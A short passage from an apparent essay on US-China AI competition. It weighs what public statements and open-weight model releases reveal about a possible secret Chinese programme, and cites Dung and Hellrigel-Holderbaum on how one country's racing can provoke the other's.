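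Public statements are weak evidence about a secret programme, since a government that had one would not announce it. Publishing model weights is somewhat better evidence against one, because a country that expected a short lead to be decisive would have good reason to keep its best methods secret. Chinese companies have published many of their strongest models, though they could stop at any time.

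China could also start racing because it thinks the United States already is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country can influence whether its opponent races, so it should not treat the opponent's choice as fixed. If the United States began a crash programme and China responded with its own, American officials could take China's programme as proof that they had been right, even if China would not have started one otherwise.
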